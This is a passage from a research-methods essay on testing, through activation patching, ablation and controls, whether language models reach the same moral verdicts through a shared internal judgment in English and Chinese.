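E is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it moves the verdict as far as the other version of the story would. Suppose D is 2.0 when the Chinese story has the parents demand the test, and −1.0 when they help. The experimenter copies a state from the Chinese run about the helpful parents into the run about the demanding ones, and D falls to −0.7. Then E = (−0.7 − 2.0) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.9. A state from the English story about the helpful parents brings D to −0.4, so E = 0.8. The transfer ratio R compares the two:

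R = E across languages / E within the language = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89

The copy within Chinese shows how large an effect a donor can have at that layer and token. An effect of 0.1 across languages would mean little transfer if the effect within Chinese were 0.9, but nearly complete transfer if it were 0.12. With effects that small, R would be mostly noise, so the experimenter should set a minimum for the effect within the language, such as 0.3, before seeing any results. Averaging the shifts over all stories before dividing also prevents a pair whose two versions hardly differ from dominating the result.

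The choice of answer words also matters. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models on up to 105 moral stories in six languages. It compared the "yes" or "no" that opened each reply with the judgment in the rest of the sentence, counting "yes" as agreement with the moral term in the question. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The rate was higher for negative questions because "yes" can then confirm either the term or its negation, depending on the language, the construction and the model. An experimenter who computed D from "yes" and "no" after negative questions could therefore mistake an answering convention for a moral difference.

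Plain questions have a milder problem, a bias towards "no", which appeared in every combination of model and language in this experiment. On average, models expressed a judgment about 22 percentage points less often when the question named it than when it named the opposite. Asking both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" and averaging the results removes most of this bias.

A habit that stays constant within the recipient run also cancels out of E, because it adds the same amount to all three values of D. But a late copy could carry over the English habit. If that added 0.5 to D after every patch, E would be 0.17 too low when D has to move from 2.0 to −1.0, and 0.17 too high for the reverse move. Patching each pair in both directions reveals this error, and averaging the two values of E removes it.

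### What each account predicts from layer to layer

The experimenter copies the last token's state at one layer at a time. In the early layers, copies from either language have no effect, so R is meaningless. The most informative layers are those where the copied state already contains information about the case but the recipient run still has to turn it into a verdict.

A full copy has a weakness at these layers. Every run has access to all the model's components, so if the model had a separate English evaluator, a copied English state might activate it in the middle of a Chinese run. R would then be high even though the languages normally use different evaluators. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can add only the difference between the two English versions to the Chinese state:

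h patched = h Chinese + (h English, opposite version − h English, same version)

Both English states carry the signal for English, so it largely cancels. If all the states are Chinese, the formula gives exactly the same result as an ordinary copy, so the effect within Chinese remains a fair comparison.

For stories on which the languages disagree, there is no opposite version to subtract. The experimenter can instead take the English state, subtract the average English state over many stories and add the average Chinese one. The four accounts then make these predictions:

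| Account | R on minimal pairs, before the verdict is complete | R on minimal pairs, once it is complete | Where the English verdict takes over when the languages disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared judgment | High | High | Few clear cases, since most disagreements are near ties |
| Separate judgments | Near zero | High if both evaluators leave their verdict in the same form | Only after the English verdict is complete |
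| Language-dependent readings | High | High | As soon as the story's content reaches the last token |
| Altered expression | High | High | Only after the layer where Chinese alters the verdict |

Separate judgments and altered expression both predict a late takeover when verdicts disagree across languages, so the minimal pairs are needed to distinguish them. Only separate judgments predict a low R while the verdict is still forming.

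Exchanging the averages also removes any leniency that Chinese adds to every case. To measure that leniency, the experimenter can add the difference between the two averages without any state from the story. If this alone shifts most Chinese verdicts by a similar amount, the languages probably differ more in a constant preference than in how the model judges particular cases.

The verdict may also form at different layers in the two languages. Liga and colleagues found that a model's preference forms at a later layer when the prompt contains the word "morally". A Chinese prompt that puts its evaluative word in a different place could make the verdict form a few layers earlier or later, and copying from layer 17 to layer 17 would then understate the transfer. The experimenter can check this by copying each English layer into several neighbouring Chinese layers.

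### Dilemmas on which the languages disagree

In a minimal pair, the English donor and the Chinese recipient describe different conduct. If the verdict follows the donor, the copy may have transferred only the fact that the parents help, which the model may then have judged by the standard it uses in Chinese. When the model's English and Chinese verdicts differ on the same dilemma, both versions describe the same conduct if the translation is sound, so a shift towards the English verdict must come from something that differs between the languages. Unlike minimal pairs, these dilemmas also show where the disagreement arises.

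For such stories, the English value of D replaces the value from the opposite version. Suppose D is +1 for the paternity case in English and −3 in Chinese, and copying the English state at layer 17 raises the Chinese value to +0.2. Then E = (0.2 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.8. If earlier tests had shown that the content arrives at layer 17 and the verdict is complete only at layer 22, this result would favour language-dependent readings. If copying the English state had no effect until layer 25, the model would probably be either altering a shared judgment in the Chinese run or judging separately there.

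Few stories are suitable for this test. On the Reddit posts that Li and colleagues used, changing the story's language flipped only about 155 verdicts per model, and many of these are probably near ties. Choosing stories because their verdicts differ also favors differences caused by accidents of wording, which may disappear in the next test. Qian and Scherrer had a similar problem with translations, so they required a minimum gap in quality between the successful and the failed run. For moral stories, the experimenter could require D to be at least 1 in one language and at most −1 in the other. The experimenter could also select stories using one set of paraphrases and run the test on another.

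Clear violations are of little use for this test. On the 33 violations in Huang and colleagues' collection, nearly every model condemned the conduct in every language. One model's answers in two languages were about as similar as two models' answers in the same language (average correlations of 0.43 and 0.46). On the 46 contested stories, one model's answers in two languages were more similar than two models' answers in the same language (0.70 and 0.62), so the contested stories leave more room for differences in how models judge.

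Dilemmas may have their own drawback, because the model may not yet have resolved them at the point where a state is copied. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used probes to find a direction in the hidden states for each of six moral foundations, and directions for dilemmas in which foundations conflict. The dilemma directions partly combined those of the foundations involved, but most of their variance was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension itself and has not yet resolved it. If so, a state copied from the middle layers could transfer the conflict between the girlfriend's dignity and the parents' authority without a verdict, and the Chinese run would still resolve it in the parents' favour. But a probe can miss a verdict encoded in another form or at another token.

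### When the copy carries only an answer

In this invented example, the Chinese run produces a verdict against the parents before the patch. A successful copy may transfer only the verdict "acceptable". To find out how much of the effect depends on the story, the experimenter compares patches from several English donor runs at the same layer.

| State copied from English | E |
|---|---|
| The same story with helpful parents | 0.8 |
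| A different moral story that the model approves of | 0.5 |
| A different moral story that the model condemns | 0.1 |
| A non-moral case that the model approves of | 0.4 |

A donor from another condemned story should not make the verdict more favourable, so its effect of 0.1 roughly measures disturbance. The donor from the other approved story has an effect of 0.5, so much of the apparent transfer does not require the right story. The remaining 0.3 depends on the story's content. These differences are approximate because the later layers may not simply add the effects together.

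If copying a state from a different, approved story changes the Chinese run's answer, the state may contain a finished "acceptable", or it may contain the other story's facts, such as someone returning a lost wallet, which the Chinese run then approves of. The first explanation is less likely if the state comes from an earlier layer. Asking the two runs different questions helps to rule out a copied answer word. Suppose the English donor run answers "no" when asked whether the helpful parents were wrong, and the Chinese run answers "no" when asked whether the demanding parents were right. A copied "no" would leave the Chinese answer unchanged, while copied approval would change it to "yes".

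If the model answers with a label, the two runs should use different labels and a different order of options. The questions also need to name "wrong" and "right" equally often, because Huang and colleagues found that models leaned towards whichever option contained the evaluative word used in the question. Reversing the options does not remove this preference.

The experimenter should also check that the patched model still answers unrelated questions normally. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B general knowledge questions while steering it with their value vectors, and its score on science and technology questions fell by only 0.28 points. If a patch shifts a moral verdict but also makes the model's chemistry answers worse, it is probably disrupting the model in general.

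### General approval, translation faults and dispensable heads

To test whether the copy carries only general approval, the experimenter needs donors that the model approves of on non-moral grounds. Liga and colleagues prepared 107 English pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, which would be a good basis for this control. The two versions in each pair have the same number of tokens, and the pairs share sentence templates with the moral ones. Translating them into Chinese would upset that balance, so the experimenter would have to restore it.

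The experimenter must also match the moral and non-moral donors on D. Mocking a child will usually produce a larger D than hacking a hedge, and could therefore have a larger effect even if the copy carries only general disapproval. If the matched moral donors still have a larger effect than the non-moral ones, part of what transfers probably depends on moral content. If they don't, the languages may share a process of evaluation that is not specific to morality.

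Hu and colleagues used a technique that could help identify the content of a copied state. They inserted hidden states into a prompt and had the model name the most relevant moral keyword or ethical principle. If the donor state produced "cruelty" and a non-moral state of equal strength produced "carelessness", the two states would differ in more than strength. However, the verdict may not depend on this content, just as it may not depend on what a probe detects.

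Translation faults are a problem mainly for stories that receive different verdicts in different languages. Huang and colleagues obtained four machine translations of each story and used two. An automatic check flagged 184 translations for problems such as a changed name or an unusual length, and the researchers excluded 71 after reading them. If two Chinese translations of the same story receive opposite verdicts about as often as the English and Chinese versions do, the wording is enough to explain the disagreement between languages.

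Stories written by native speakers avoid translation. The experimenter could take the difference between two versions of an English story about a broken promise and add it to a Chinese run about another broken promise. The two stories would no longer match exactly, so E would probably be lower. But if native and translated stories gave a similar R, faulty translation would be unlikely to explain the result.

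To find out whether both languages also need the same parts, the experimenter identifies the most influential attention heads separately in English and Chinese, then disables each set while the model judges new Chinese stories:

necessity ratio = (drop with English heads disabled − drop with random heads disabled) / (drop with Chinese heads disabled − drop with random heads disabled)

Suppose the preference for the right member of each Chinese pair drops by 18% without the English heads, 22% without the Chinese heads and 2% without random heads. Subtracting the random drop from the other two gives a ratio of 16/20, or 0.8. This test measures the loss in the model's own answer, whereas the main grammar ablation by Brinkmann and colleagues measured what probes could still detect.

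When disabling a head in a Chinese run, the experimenter should replace its output with its average over Chinese prompts, since an English average could introduce a signal for English. Disabling the same heads should also affect answers to factual questions in the same format less than it affects moral verdicts.

### Unnatural hidden states

Even with these controls, an intervention may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods: adding an average difference, replacing a state with its sparse-feature approximation, and exchanging a learned part of a state. All three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

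Some of these differences are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Others are misleading, as Grant and colleagues show with a small artificial network. The network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and recognises A when at least one of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. When the researchers add the average difference between A and B to one B state, the network classifies it as A, but only because the third unit becomes active, which never happens with a natural input. Someone who looked only at the answer would think the intervention had reproduced the normal process. Adding the same difference to the other B state also makes the network answer A, but by activating the first unit, as some natural A inputs do.

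Grant and colleagues also extend this network to show that an intervention can look safe in one context and fail in another. The altered state still gives A when an additional input from the context is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, C, when that input is above 0.75. Without the intervention, C appears only when the input reaches 1. This is a reason to repeat each patch in a moral test with different wordings of the question and with unrelated text before the story.

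Copying the last token's full state from the English run inserts a state that the model really produced, but combines it with Chinese states at all the other tokens, which never happens naturally. Adding the difference between two English states avoids importing the signal for English, but creates a state that neither run produced. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a result that holds with both is more convincing.

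Experimenters can measure how unusual a patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, includes such a check. It computes the average μ of a component's natural states and their covariance Σ, then measures how far the patched state a lies from them:

distance = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

By default, the library flags distances above 2. For a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, that cutoff would flag almost everything, because even ordinary states would typically be about √2560, or 51, from the average. The experimenter would have to derive the cutoff from natural Chinese runs. The library also labels an unusual state harmful if the patch has a substantial effect. A successful transfer has a substantial effect by definition, so the label adds little to the distance, which is still useful as a warning.

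Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model by training the intervention to produce states close to natural ones. Accuracy did not fall when this constraint was mild. They point out that smaller differences from natural states lower the risk of activating unused pathways but do not eliminate it, and that they have no general method for identifying which differences are harmful.

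### A direction that normally does nothing

After a successful full copy, the experimenter may want to know which part of the state carries the verdict. A common approach is to search for one direction and exchange only the component along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this exchange can change the answer as intended even though the model does not normally use that direction.

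Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first entry, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third entry carries the number to the output, since the first has no influence and the second is always zero. Suppose an experimenter swaps the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) between a run with x = 1 and a run with x = 5. The state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the first entry differs between the runs, and the swap carries that difference into the second entry, which is normally zero but can affect the output. The result can therefore wrongly suggest that the network stores the number it outputs along this direction.

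In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the rest still works. When Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third entry, which does carry the number, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also reject the correct answer. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. In GPT-2, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in feed-forward layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, while the model solved the task 91.6% of the time.

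The reply shows that the proposed test is unreliable, but a direction could still work through an entry that is inactive in every normal run. The result would then tell us little about how the model ordinarily reaches a verdict. Creating a state that no input produces does not by itself prove that this has happened. For example, exchanging only the third entry gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, yet the exchange works through the normal path.

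Makelov and colleagues argue that the problem is less likely when experimenters patch the residual stream, as a moral test would, than when they patch the inside of a feed-forward network. Copying whole states also avoids having to choose a direction. If experimenters search for a direction, they should use only English runs and then test it on Chinese runs, because searching for whatever direction makes English patches work in Chinese could turn up a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They should also remove the direction from normal runs and check that the verdict weakens.

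### One result, several explanations

A high R would support a simple description in which the model uses one variable, the moral evaluation, for both languages, and changing that variable changes the verdict in either language. Causal abstraction is a formal framework for testing such descriptions. Researchers map parts of the network to variables in a simple algorithm, intervene on both, and count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

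This test can become too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm can be matched to any neural network that solves the same task, given fairly weak assumptions and no limit on the complexity of the mapping. In their experiments, complex mappings even matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random, untrained weights. The task was to work out which of two people receives something, as in the sentences about Susan and Mary that Zhang and colleagues used. The match could not have revealed how these models solve the task, because they can't solve it and the mapping itself had learned to produce the right answers.

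The proof does not guarantee that a mapping learned from a limited number of examples will work on new ones, so testing on new stories offers some protection. The basic moral test is also much stricter, because a direct copy has no mapping to train. If the direct copy fails and the experimenter trains a network to convert English states into Chinese ones, success would show less about the model, since the converter might do part of the judging. Using a linear converter reduces this risk. The experimenter should also repeat the procedure with an untrained model, where any success must come from the converter.

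Even with strict mappings, more than one description can fit the same results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study both cells and organs, and neither level is the only real one. A model might likewise use partly different attention heads to carry out the same steps in English and Chinese. This would count as two processes if we distinguish them by their heads, but one if we distinguish them by their steps.

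Williams and colleagues suggest choosing a description according to what it helps researchers explain, predict or change. If researchers want a correction made in English to work in Chinese, shared attention heads matter more than similar steps. Similar steps may be enough to predict the model's Chinese verdicts from its English ones.

### When nothing transfers

A low transfer ratio (R) is hard to interpret unless copying within Chinese has a large effect at the same layer and token. Suppose an experimenter tests 150 pairs and the effect across languages has a standard deviation of 0.6 between pairs. The average effect then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.1. If the average is 0.05 across languages and 0.9 within Chinese, the transfer ratio is probably no higher than 0.15/0.9, or 17%. If the effect within Chinese is only 0.15, the ratio could be as high as 0.15/0.15, or 100%, so the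 test would rule out very little.

Even a precisely measured failure applies only to the place tested. A moral verdict, like the choice between related output languages, might depend on tokens other than the last one. The experimenter could copy the states at the words that differ between the two versions, but differences between English and Chinese word order make it hard to decide which tokens correspond.

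Backup heads make failures even harder to interpret. If disabling the heads found in English doesn't change the Chinese verdicts, the model may not need those heads in Chinese, or backup heads may have replaced them. Holding all later heads at their normal outputs during the ablation shows how much the disabled heads usually contribute, but it also creates another unnatural combination of states.

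Tests with sparse features can also fail because the dictionary misses the part of the state that carries the verdict. The experimenter should therefore exchange the complete states first, then the features alone, and then what the features leave out. If exchanging the features does not change the verdict but exchanging the rest does, the failure is not evidence that the model judges the case separately in each language.

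A clear result in one model might not hold in others. Most of the copying and steering experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Lim and colleagues found that larger models did more of their processing in the language of the prompt. The test also assumes the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, a patch at the end of the question affects only the start of that text, and the verdict may depend mainly on what the model writes afterwards.

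Copying or disabling internal states requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial models. For those models they can only compare answers, as Huang and colleagues did with a group that included Claude, GPT and Gemini. They took each model's answers in each language, removed the pattern common to all models, and looked for the set of answers that was most similar. In 39 of 48 cases, the closest match came from the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. When the models answered in free sentences instead of choosing between labelled statements, the number fell to 15. Huang and colleagues warn that even the stronger result is not evidence of an internal state independent of language. A company could train two separate evaluators towards the same preferences, and their answers would show the same resemblance.
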